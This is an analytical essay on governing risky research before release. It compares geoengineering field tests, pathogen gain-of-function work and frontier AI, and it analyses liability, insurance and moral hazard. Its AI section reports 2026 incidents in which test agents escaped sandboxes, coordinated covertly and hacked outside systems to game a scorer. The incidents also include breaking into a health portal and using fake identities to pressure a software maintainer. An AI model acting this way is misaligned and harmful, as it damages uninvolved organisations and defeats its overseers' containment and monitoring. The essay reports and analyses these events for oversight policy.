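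Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), the Sámi learned of the flight from an Indigenous environmental network that campaigned against geoengineering, not from Harvard. The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations, then joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding the flight's cancellation. The council complained in a notice about its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* that nobody had consulted the Sámi or Swedish society. In March 2021, the committee advised Harvard to suspend the flight until a consultation had taken place, and the Keutsch Group accepted the advice.

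More than 30 Indigenous organisations then asked Harvard to end the project. In the Saami Council's *Indigenous Peoples call on Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx project* (2021), they warned of disrupted monsoons, military use and termination shock, the rapid warming that would make it unsafe to stop once deployment had begun. They said the technology distracted from cutting emissions and was contrary to living in harmony with nature. They also called the 2010 biodiversity decision a de facto moratorium. The researchers maintained that SCoPEx complied with the decision because it would not affect biodiversity.

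Most of these objections were about deployment and who would control it rather than the balloon flight itself, so even a flawless safety review of the flight would not have answered them. A review of an AI training run could have the same weakness if it covered only the run's safety and the objectors cared about what the research would lead to.

The planned consultation never took place. In *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's announcement of the cancellation, Shaw and Stock write that the team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work. Keutsch ended the project in March 2024, ten years after the first proposal, and Harvard expected to use the balloon platform for unrelated research. Jinnah, who served on the committee, and Dove report that technical problems and difficulties with public engagement both contributed to the decision.

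### Rival lessons

The ETC Group (2024), a campaign organisation that had opposed SCoPEx from the start, called the cancellation a victory for civil society and Indigenous peoples. Keith told the *New York Times* that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". He wondered whether a less open project with a few limited checks would have worked better, though he did not favour complete secrecy.

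In April 2024, a team led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study a method of brightening clouds. City staff had given permission, but the organisers avoided publicity beforehand because they feared that critics would try to stop them. The city council halted the test and then voted to end it, although independent studies had found no harm to health or the environment. Discretion failed faster in Alameda than openness had at Harvard, but this is weak evidence that discretion always fails, because a quiet test that succeeded might never come to public attention.

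Members of the SCoPEx committee mostly blame timing. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024), a former chair recalls that the committee started work several years into the project, too late to influence early choices. Outsiders saw it as an afterthought, and some accused Harvard of creating it to justify the experiment. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues argue in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024) that standard or central rules, set in advance, would reduce such tensions. Talati, a former co-chair, rejects the conclusion that governance cannot work for small experiments. She has heard that conclusion both from people who want fewer rules and from people who want no research.

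The committee's members have a professional interest in this reading, but the dates support it. Harvard's researchers had designed the experiment before anyone was in a position to question the design. Earlier consultation still might not have won consent, because the Saami Council opposed the technology itself. Australian researchers did get the local Indigenous organisation's agreement to test cloud brightening near the Great Barrier Reef, and the organisation sent an observer. Their project aimed to protect the reef, so the people they asked had a direct interest in the result.

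People also disagree about whose consent should count. Some believe a local community must be able to refuse a controversial experiment. Others reply that a few residents should not be able to veto research that might help vulnerable people worldwide. Consulting the neighbours makes most sense when they bear the risk, as they would with a pathogen laboratory. A harmless balloon experiment could contribute to changing the global climate, and nobody has found a practical way to consult everyone affected. The same would be true of research on frontier AI models, whose effects would reach far beyond the towns that host the data centres.

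### ARIA's rules for outdoor tests

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, has tried to start the process earlier. Its £56.8 million climate cooling programme supports 22 teams, five of which plan outdoor experiments. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to ARIA’s announcement on research projects*, Pete Irvine, a solar geoengineering researcher, called the programme the largest single funding effort to date.

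Under ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, the effects of an experiment must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and teams may not release toxic materials. A team must first identify the communities it might affect and the permits it needs. ARIA then pays for consultation before anyone has agreed on a site, and puts the experiment on hold if there isn't enough local support. Independent assessors examine the environmental and legal questions, and the community can comment on their findings and help design the experiment.

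An outside committee then reviews the scientific value, the risks, the consultation and the wider social consequences. According to ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance*, the committee can refuse a plan when a team first submits it, but ARIA's leadership makes the final decision on a revised plan. Members receive a fixed fee that does not depend on their recommendations. Before an experiment begins, ARIA publishes the committee's advice and the chief executive's reply, and committee members can publicly criticise the decision.

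In December 2025, ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved funding for a series of tests in which researchers would pump seawater onto Arctic sea ice in winter, where it would freeze and thicken the ice. ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025) records that Gur accepted that the team had obtained free, prior and informed consent from the two Canadian communities where it would work. He told staff to try to consult the national and international Inuit organisations before the tests started and to build their consent over time, but in effect ARIA made only the local communities' consent a condition. He also required an independent check that the team had respected Indigenous rights, and a record of how it would handle dissent and withdrawal of consent.

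These rules address the complaint that review came too late for SCoPEx. But ARIA both promotes the research and makes the final decision, and it has not yet had to approve anything as contentious as releasing particles into the stratosphere. It ruled out such releases when it announced the projects, according to SRM360, a website that covers the field. In early 2026, ARIA had final assessments for only the sea-ice experiment.

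### Private companies and investors

ARIA's rules apply only to projects it funds. Stardust Solutions, a start-up based in Israel with offices in the United States, announced in 2025 that it had raised $60 million from venture capitalists and billionaires, about four-fifths of the budget of ARIA's programme. Stardust is developing its own reflective particle, which it intends to patent and sell to governments.

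When Talati reviewed the company's record in December 2025, it had published no peer-reviewed research, disclosed nothing about its outdoor activity and accepted no outside oversight. It had begun lobbying the US government and had promised to publish results in early 2026. Talati is not neutral, since she sits on ARIA's committee and runs a group that campaigns for stronger governance.

Stardust had earlier hired Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations official, to recommend how it should govern itself. He advised it to be as transparent as possible, seek outside validation and consider making its intellectual property freely available. The company welcomed the advice, but by April 2025 it had not said it would give up control of its technology, according to Jinnah and Dove. By contrast, ARIA requires its teams to publish all experimental data and let other researchers use their patents for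 free.

Stardust's business plan also strengthens the slippery slope argument. SCoPEx researchers renounced patents and avoided deployment hardware to reduce their stake in the outcome. Stardust's investors will probably earn a return only if governments buy the product, which gives the company a reason to promote deployment while it is still studying the side effects. Most frontier AI developers have a similar incentive to promote their systems while still studying the side effects.

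Voluntary review can put the most open projects at a disadvantage. Talati notes that ARIA has had to answer criticism from prominent scientists and formal requests for information, while Stardust attracted little public attention until recently. She cites AI as a warning about technology that spreads faster than the rules for it, and thinks there is still a little time to avoid this in geoengineering.

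Jinnah and Dove want national public bodies with legal authority over experiments, including privately funded ones. They prefer public funding for the research, partly because a funder can withhold money until the review is complete. As a legal model, they cite the permits that some governments already require for weather modification.

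## Can AI research do harm before release, as pathogen research can?

In 2026, AI models that companies were still training or testing broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the research. Most of the damage disclosed so far is stolen credentials and copied data.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident began at OpenAI and affected Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It gave the tasks to agents, models that use software tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but agents got around the controls on their internet access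 and began leaving messages for one another.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work at OpenAI's offices, which took six days in total. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

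Agents ran code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials, according to OpenAI's technical report. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's statement that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to cybersecurity tests. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led the company to its own agents.

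The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could look for a motive. Greenblatt writes that agents most often joined the attack to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. In both accounts, the agents were cheating on a test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

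Most of the agents already had the correct answer. Many kept going because they had read that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

The behaviour had started two months earlier, in ordinary training. On May 8, an agent tried to get online because its spreadsheet task depended on linked files it could not open. Four days later, another agent left a note asking others for a missing protein database file. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, and around that time a team inside OpenAI noticed. When a monitoring tool raised an alert in late June, the staff on call said the test did not need to be stopped.

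OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest from April, in which three models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious, a model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Another model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems. The third model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

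The first model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the third and newest model stopped. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but acknowledges that three isolated cases cannot show that newer models behave better.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in the last week of July. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the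 first alert and found no resulting harm.

The agent used deception to finish its task, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

The July attack and the incidents at Anthropic and AISI all came from tests of hacking ability, in which the testers had deliberately left off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The Medicare case came from a much more ordinary task. In June, OpenAI had an internal agent research public spending on medicine in Australia. Nobody had asked the agent to break into anything, but after failing to get some of the data by permitted means, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved files that were not public. This agent also lacked the usual safeguards, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).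 TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) calls the setting an internal capability evaluation, while BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* calls it a training exercise.

The portal held aggregate statistics, and the Australian government does not believe the agent saw anyone's personal medical information. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told Australia on September 10, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a public tip-off inbox. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. The government has since set up a taskforce.

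There were other incidents, but nobody outside the companies has a reliable count. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one alleged case, on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours. No court has tested these claims, and a loss of control does not necessarily mean a successful attack. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, but that count alone does not show how many did any harm.

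### Were these ordinary security failures?

Some of the companies' own evidence suggests that these were ordinary security failures, which better isolation and monitoring would prevent. Anthropic had told the models in its three incidents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. It therefore considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around a model) than to a failure of alignment. It adds that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that incidents at three companies involved the same contractor, which also suggests a weakness in how the industry runs its tests.

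At OpenAI, too, better precautions would have helped. The company later found that using the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could cut its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Its system for monitoring models' reasoning did not cover the July tests. OpenAI estimates that if it had, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) both focus on the signs that the company missed.

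Bonta is blunter in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, where he dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If that is true, OpenAI's culture cannot fully explain the problem.

The security explanation fits Anthropic's incidents best, because the models had an open connection and false information about it. It fits AISI's less well, because AISI had allowed internet access on purpose and no agent escaped, though cutting off the internet would have protected the maintainer. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete as intended, which may have pushed agents towards more extreme methods. But agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had the instructions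 they needed.

OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company found that agents had searched for hidden files and probed network settings increasingly often during a training run, and that the training had reinforced this behavior. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

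Better isolation would probably have prevented nearly all of the harm so far. But OpenAI had tested the sandbox that failed, and sandboxes now have to contain models that search for weaknesses in them and are getting better at finding them.

Even if the security explanation were entirely right, there would still be a case for rules at the research stage. The possible anthrax exposure that helped prompt the 2014 US funding pause was an ordinary lapse, and biosafety levels exist largely because people in laboratories make mistakes. If AI failures are also mostly ordinary lapses, containment standards would do more good than limits on what developers may train.

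### Comparing AI with biology and geoengineering

| Question | Pathogen experiments | Small geoengineering tests | Frontier AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the experiment escape? | Yes, and an infection can spread by itself | Particles drift, but are too few to matter | Agents have attacked outside systems, but so far staff could end the runs |
| Are testing and use separate? | Mostly | Yes, by scale | Barely |
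| Can rules define the dangerous work in advance? | Partly, by its likely outcome | Yes, by the amount and type of material | For hacking tests, but not for many ordinary tasks |
| Who pays for the research? | Largely public funders | Donors, public agencies and some investors | Mostly the companies |
| Can outsiders see it? | Partly, through funders and review committees | Usually, once it is outdoors | Seldom, unless the company reports it or someone notices an attack |
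| Does it supply safety knowledge? | Some, but its value is disputed | Yes, about particles, but little about the climate | Yes, a great deal |

A pathogen that escapes a laboratory can keep spreading after the laboratory closes. The 2026 AI incidents were much easier to contain than an outbreak, because the agents relied on computers that their developers or testers controlled, and in none of Anthropic's cases did a model copy itself elsewhere. Some effects did outlast the runs. Stolen credentials remain usable until someone cancels them, and AISI had to work with GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove what its agents had left there.

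That advantage depends on developers noticing in time, and it may not last. OpenAI's alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. According to an opinion column in The New Indian Express, Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a somewhat more capable group of agents, if equally misaligned, could seize the internet through a persistent botnet, or network of hijacked computers. Amodei was arguing for slower development, and his timing is a guess. But like an escaped pathogen, a model running on other people's computers would be hard to stop, because closing the laboratory would not be enough.

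Testing and use are less separate in AI than in either older field. Geoengineering tests are far smaller than deployment, and a ferret experiment has no commercial version. An AI agent in a test can use the same tools and the same internet as one at work. A paying customer might have requested the task given to the Medicare agent. Even the models had trouble distinguishing tests from real use. Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing its package would be unacceptable if the internet was real, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

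A test that asks a model to hack something is easy to identify as dangerous in advance. But agents went outside their permissions during a spreadsheet exercise, a search for a protein file and research on medical spending, none of which anyone would have put on a list of hazardous experiments. A rule based on the subject of the work would have missed the early signs at OpenAI. A better trigger for precautions would be a capable model with access to tools that could affect other systems. OpenAI now uses a similar trigger for monitoring, which it requires in all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The trigger covers a lot of harmless work, so it suits a fairly light precaution such as monitoring much better than it suits a ban.

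Private funding leaves little room for grant conditions like those in biology. The companies also did not bear all the consequences of their mistakes. Hugging Face, Services Australia and a software maintainer had to deal with tests they had not agreed to and did not benefit from. The New Indian Express column points out that market pressure does little here, because customers can abandon a product that harms them, but the agents attacked third parties. Liability can make the company pay for some of the harm, but only after it has happened.

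It is unclear how much liability would change developers' behavior. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, much less than the cost of a frontier training run. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through misconduct.

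Outsiders saw very little of this research while it was going on. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, but the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing until it contacted them. California alleges that OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had made 27 of them public by the time of the lawsuit. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by going back over old runs, and then took about 30 days to tell Australia, which is how long NIH gives laboratories to report most significant problems.

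Voluntary access has limits too. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and METR took no payment for the work. But the agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the breach, and nearly all their data came from one week, so they could not study the training runs in which the behaviour began. METR wants future investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

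The last comparison favours AI research the most. Geoengineering tests can measure how particles behave but not what they would do to the monsoon, and scientists still disagree about whether the ferret experiments made anyone safer. AI tests examine the systems that people will use. They revealed that agents would pool their work without permission and that an impossible task can push a model into extreme behaviour. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board in July were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Developers can act on this finding, for example by training models to stop when a task is broken.

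However, much of this knowledge came from reviewing records after the damage, and some of those records had existed since May. OpenAI could have learned a good deal of it from the spreadsheet and protein tasks, without harming Hugging Face.

### AI gain-of-function research

The closest counterpart to gain-of-function research is work that brings out a dangerous ability in an AI model to measure it. Testers may switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, give the model more tools and time, or train it further in that ability. ExploitGym and AISI's challenge both involved switching off filters.

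The analogy with biology is only partly right, because Fouchier and Kawaoka gave viruses a new property, whereas a test with the filters off mostly reveals abilities that a model already has. Reinforcement learning is closer to the ferret experiments, because a model rewarded for successful hacking gets better at hacking. A test can also add abilities by accident. OpenAI thinks its agents achieved far more by sharing discoveries and computing power than any one of them might have alone.

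The main argument for this work is that developers need it to choose safeguards. A developer that has only seen a model refuse dangerous requests doesn't know what would happen if someone got around the refusals or stole the weights. Researchers also need a model that deceives to check whether a new method detects deception. Dangerous abilities are often part of useful ones. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help either a defender or an attacker, and declining to measure that ability wouldn't remove it. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' capabilities soon, so defenders have reason to want information about those capabilities early.

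AISI also thinks its incident shows the value of testing, because the incident came to light before more capable systems were in wide use. But AISI's agents targeted real people, and a vigilant maintainer stopped the worst attempt. AISI admits it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

One argument against this testing is that the tests themselves caused most of the known harm. To measure a model's full ability, testers have to remove some of the protections that would contain it, at the point when they know least about it. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The results can also be hard to interpret, just as critics questioned what ferret experiments show about people. A model that attacks infrastructure in a test may do so far less often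 with its normal safeguards, as OpenAI's hundredfold difference suggests. A company could also describe much of its capability research as measurement, because almost any new ability could be dangerous to someone.

Most of these objections are to how testers ran the experiments, which they can change without giving up the measurements. To find out what a model can do, testers have to turn off filters that make it refuse, but they can keep a monitor that only watches, because it doesn't affect the model's answers unless someone stops the run. AISI is now adding live monitoring, checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and a requirement to justify internet access for each evaluation. It had already restricted network access in its other evaluations, so the precautions were practical.

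Training a model to be better at something dangerous, just to see how far it can go, is harder to defend than testing an existing model with its filters off. Testers can turn the filters back on after a test, but a model that has learned a new way to attack computers keeps that ability for as long as anyone keeps its weights. Before approving such training, a reviewer could reasonably ask for more, including an explanation of why testing existing models would not answer the question and a plan for storing or deleting the trained model.

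## Does research into powerful AI create moral hazard?

The moral hazard argument combines two worries about AI. The economic worry is that a developer could not pay for the worst harm its model might do. The behavioural worry is that people who expect a remedy, such as better safety techniques, may become less careful. A company with no faith in safety research can still create the economic problem, and people with no money at stake can still become less careful.

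### Gains for the company, losses for everyone else

Suppose an AI company has $100 billion in assets and plans a training run with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Now suppose a precaution costing $5 billion would remove the risk. The precaution would be worthwhile for society, but the company would be spending $5 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion. It will refuse, even if the courts are certain to make it hand over everything it owns.

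Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". It has even less reason to pay for precautions that would make a disaster smaller. If the company could limit the damage to $200 billion, society's expected loss would fall by $8 billion, but the company would gain nothing because it would go bankrupt either way. Containment measures often limit damage in this way, although they also prevent small accidents that the company would have to pay for.

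The example leaves out some reasons for a company to be careful. Shareholders would also lose the company's market value, which may be far higher than the value of its assets. Executives care about their reputations and, in the worst cases, would suffer the disaster along with everyone else. These are real incentives, but the losses to the company and its executives would still be much smaller than the harm to millions of other people.

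Companies don't receive all the benefits of their inventions either. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value they created, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI is similar, developers could have too little reason both to build useful systems and to make them safe. This weakens the claim that developers must be moving too fast overall. It doesn't justify refusing the $5 billion precaution, which saves society twice its cost no matter how valuable the model is.

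### Liability and insurance

Liability works best when the victim can prove who caused the harm and the developer can afford to pay. Hugging Face, for example, is an identifiable victim with records of the attack. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which is hard to define for research that nobody has done before. Strict liability avoids that problem by making the developer pay for any harm the activity causes. Under either rule, victims can't collect more than the developer has. Both rules also work badly when the harm is spread thinly over many people or has several possible causes.

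Insurance could fill the gap in principle, but a law would have to require it. A policy covering the full $1 trillion would cost at least $10 billion, so the company would have a good reason to take the $5 billion precaution if the insurer waived the premium in return. However, the company has little reason to buy that much insurance voluntarily, because any cover beyond its own $100 billion protects the victims rather than the company.

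Insurers would also struggle to offer it. They usually set prices using past claims, and a frontier model has never caused a catastrophe. They rely on few of their customers having accidents at the same time, but one flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of them at once. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have roughly $700 billion in capital between them. That is less than the loss in the example, so an insurer that promised to cover it would itself be judgment-proof.

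Insurance can also make customers less careful, which is the original meaning of moral hazard. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) gives the example of a property owner who does less to prevent fires because the insurer will bear most of the loss. Insurers deal with this by inspecting buildings and making customers pay part of each claim. An AI insurer could demand access to a developer's tests and refuse to cover a badly contained training run. It would then do much of a regulator's work and need the same expertise.

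The United States has faced a version of this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must carry private insurance and, after a serious accident at any plant, pay into a shared fund. Together, these provide about $16 billion. The shared fund gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants, but the law caps the industry's liability, so victims or taxpayers would bear most of a much larger loss. A similar cap for AI would legally protect companies from paying for the full harm of a large enough accident.

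Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed making AI companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose the training run in the example also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same danger. The company's assets cover only $1 billion of the $10 billion expected loss. A court could make up the remaining $9 billion by charging $90 billion for the minor accident, since 10% of $90 billion is $9 billion. The company could barely afford this, and would now have a reason to buy the precaution. But the court would have to impose an enormous penalty for an accident that did little damage, based on an estimate of what might have happened. The method also fails if the catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first.

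A regulator could require the $5 billion precaution before the run. The company's ability to pay afterwards would then no longer matter, which is a good economic reason to have rules at the research stage. But the regulator would have to know which precautions are worth their cost, and nobody can currently supply a figure like the example's 1% for a real training run.

### When a remedy weakens caution

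The behavioural argument is best known from solar geoengineering. If people learn that particles in the stratosphere could cool the planet, they may put less effort into cutting emissions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe an analogy by the legal scholar Albert Lin, in which geoengineering research is an insurance policy, the government is the insurer and the public is the customer. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a short guide to the term, calls "moral hazard" a misnomer and describes the effect as "crowding out", because one response to climate change displaces another.

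A more general name is risk compensation, which means taking more risks in response to a safety improvement. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, cancelling its benefits. Later research on seat belt laws mostly found that they saved lives, so people can compensate for a safety improvement without losing all of its benefit.

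Some risk compensation is sensible. A driver with better brakes can go slightly faster and still be safer than before. Reynolds (2014), in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation*, argues that if the aim of climate policy is to minimise climate risks, concern about such compensation is no reason to restrict geoengineering research, though he identifies three ways in which the compensation could do real harm. *Solar Climate Intervention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that the usual argument assumes governments already cut emissions by the right amount and would carefully adjust that amount if a new option appeared, both of which are doubtful given their record.

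Risk compensation, in which people relax their efforts because they expect a remedy, is most dangerous when they expect too much of it or when others will suffer if it fails.

### What the geoengineering experiments found

Researchers have tested whether hearing about geoengineering makes people less willing to cut emissions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo call the earlier results mixed. An American study found that reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, and that the size of the drop depended on how the text described geoengineering. Another found that it increased support for a carbon tax, and a German study found that it made people more willing to invest in cutting emissions.

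Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tried to improve on these studies by hiding their purpose and using real money. They gave 2,284 Americans short texts on three current topics. For one of the texts, some participants read about solar geoengineering, others about ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and the rest about racism. Participants could then donate up to 30 pence they had earned in the study. Of those who read about geoengineering, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3% for cutting emissions and 14.8% for racism. Interest in a climate petition, support for a carbon tax and plans to reduce personal emissions did not differ significantly either.

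At their strictest confidence level, the researchers also ruled out a change of 5 percentage points or more in the share of people donating to the climate charity. But only about 15% of people donated, so a somewhat smaller drop could still matter. The donations were also tiny, and participants made them minutes after reading a single text.

Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, used a less artificial setting, running Facebook advertisements for a large American environmental organisation. Some were about geoengineering and others about cutting emissions, and three experiments produced about 340,000 observations. In the first, which reached 171,607 users, the two kinds of advertisement attracted about the same share of "likes". Extreme messages were a partial exception. Among users interested in geoengineering or the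 chemtrail conspiracy theory, 2.83% liked the organisation's page after an advertisement calling geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse", compared with 0.73% after one that presented it as part of a sensible policy. This is weak evidence because the percentages represent only about 14 and 3 likes.

These studies show how people react on their own, but a government deciding whether to cut emissions also has to guess what other governments will do. Laboratory games can include this guesswork. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, put 120 students into groups of three and gave each student 100 tokens a round, which they could spend on preventing a shared loss. Average spending in the later rounds was 32.6 tokens without geoengineering and 41.0 when players knew they could use it afterwards.

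The players may have been trying to protect themselves from one another. Whoever wanted the most geoengineering set the level for the whole group, and groups used about 25% more than was best for them. Players could reduce the need for geoengineering and the harm from its overuse by spending more on prevention.

*Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) used another game, in which each group of four received a total of 200 tokens. Contributing 100 tokens removed the threat completely, and contributing less reduced the loss. Of the 104 participants, 48 also had access to a free technology, which any one player could use if the group contributed less than 100 tokens. It would either save everyone's remaining tokens or destroy them all, and these participants knew its chance of success before they decided how much to contribute. The other 56 played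 without it.

| Chance that the technology works | Average contribution per group | Groups that removed the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Technology not available | 77.9 tokens | 7.7% |
| 10% | 95.0 tokens | 38.9% |
| 30% | 92.3 tokens | 33.3% |
| 50% | 93.2 tokens | 36.1% |
| 90% | 65.4 tokens | 8.3% |

A risky remedy made players more careful, although theory had predicted no effect or lower contributions. When the remedy was 90% likely to work, players chose to use it about 80% of the time, and contributions were lower than with no remedy at all. The drop in contributions was not statistically significant, so the game doesn't establish that a reliable remedy weakens caution. But it shows that evidence about remedies people fear may not apply to remedies they trust.

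Expecting moral hazard can also do harm. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), one player acted as a policymaker who could use geoengineering, while the others, as citizens, decided how much to contribute to ordinary prevention. Citizens kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, and so held back a technology that would have made everyone better off.

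Together, the experiments give little support to the idea that ordinary people will stop caring about emissions when they hear about geoengineering, but they provide much less evidence about politics. In a 2024 survey experiment with 2,509 Americans, average support for climate policies did not differ significantly between those who received balanced information about stratospheric particles and the rest. Corry (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions*, responded that it was "a huge leap" to conclude that moral hazard should not discourage research, because public opinion may not decide whether countries cut emissions.

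Companies and politicians with an interest in delaying emissions cuts may matter more. Wagner's *Geoengineering* (2021) gives the example of Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who in 2008 promoted geoengineering as an alternative to emissions cuts while Congress was debating climate legislation that failed. It is hard to know whether such arguments changed anything because, as SRM360's *Facts and Myths* points out, nobody can observe the emissions of a world in which geoengineering was never an option.

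### Can safety research lead to more risk?

AI safety research could have a similar effect if it makes larger training runs look acceptable. In the simplest case, total risk is the risk per unit of scale multiplied by the scale. If safety research halves the risk per unit, total risk falls only if scale less than doubles. For instance, 10 units of scale at a risk of 1% each carry a total risk of about 10%. At 0.5% each, 15 units carry about 7.5%, but 30 units carry about 15%. If risk grows faster than scale, a smaller expansion cancels the improvement. When risk grows with the square of scale, an increase in scale of about 41% is enough.

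How far a developer scales up a model depends partly on how much of the harm it pays for. Suppose a model's benefit, in billions of dollars, is 20 times the square root of its scale, so each extra unit of scale adds less than the one before. The developer receives all of this benefit. Each unit also causes $10 billion of expected harm, which safety research reduces to $5 billion. The developer expands until the cost to it of one more unit would equal the benefit.

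| Harm the developer pays for | Safety research | Scale | Benefit | Expected harm | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Before | 1 | $20bn | $10bn | +$10bn |
| All | After | 4 | $40bn | $20bn | +$20bn |
| A quarter | Before | 16 | $80bn | $160bn | −$80bn |
| A quarter | After | 64 | $160bn | $320bn | −$160bn |

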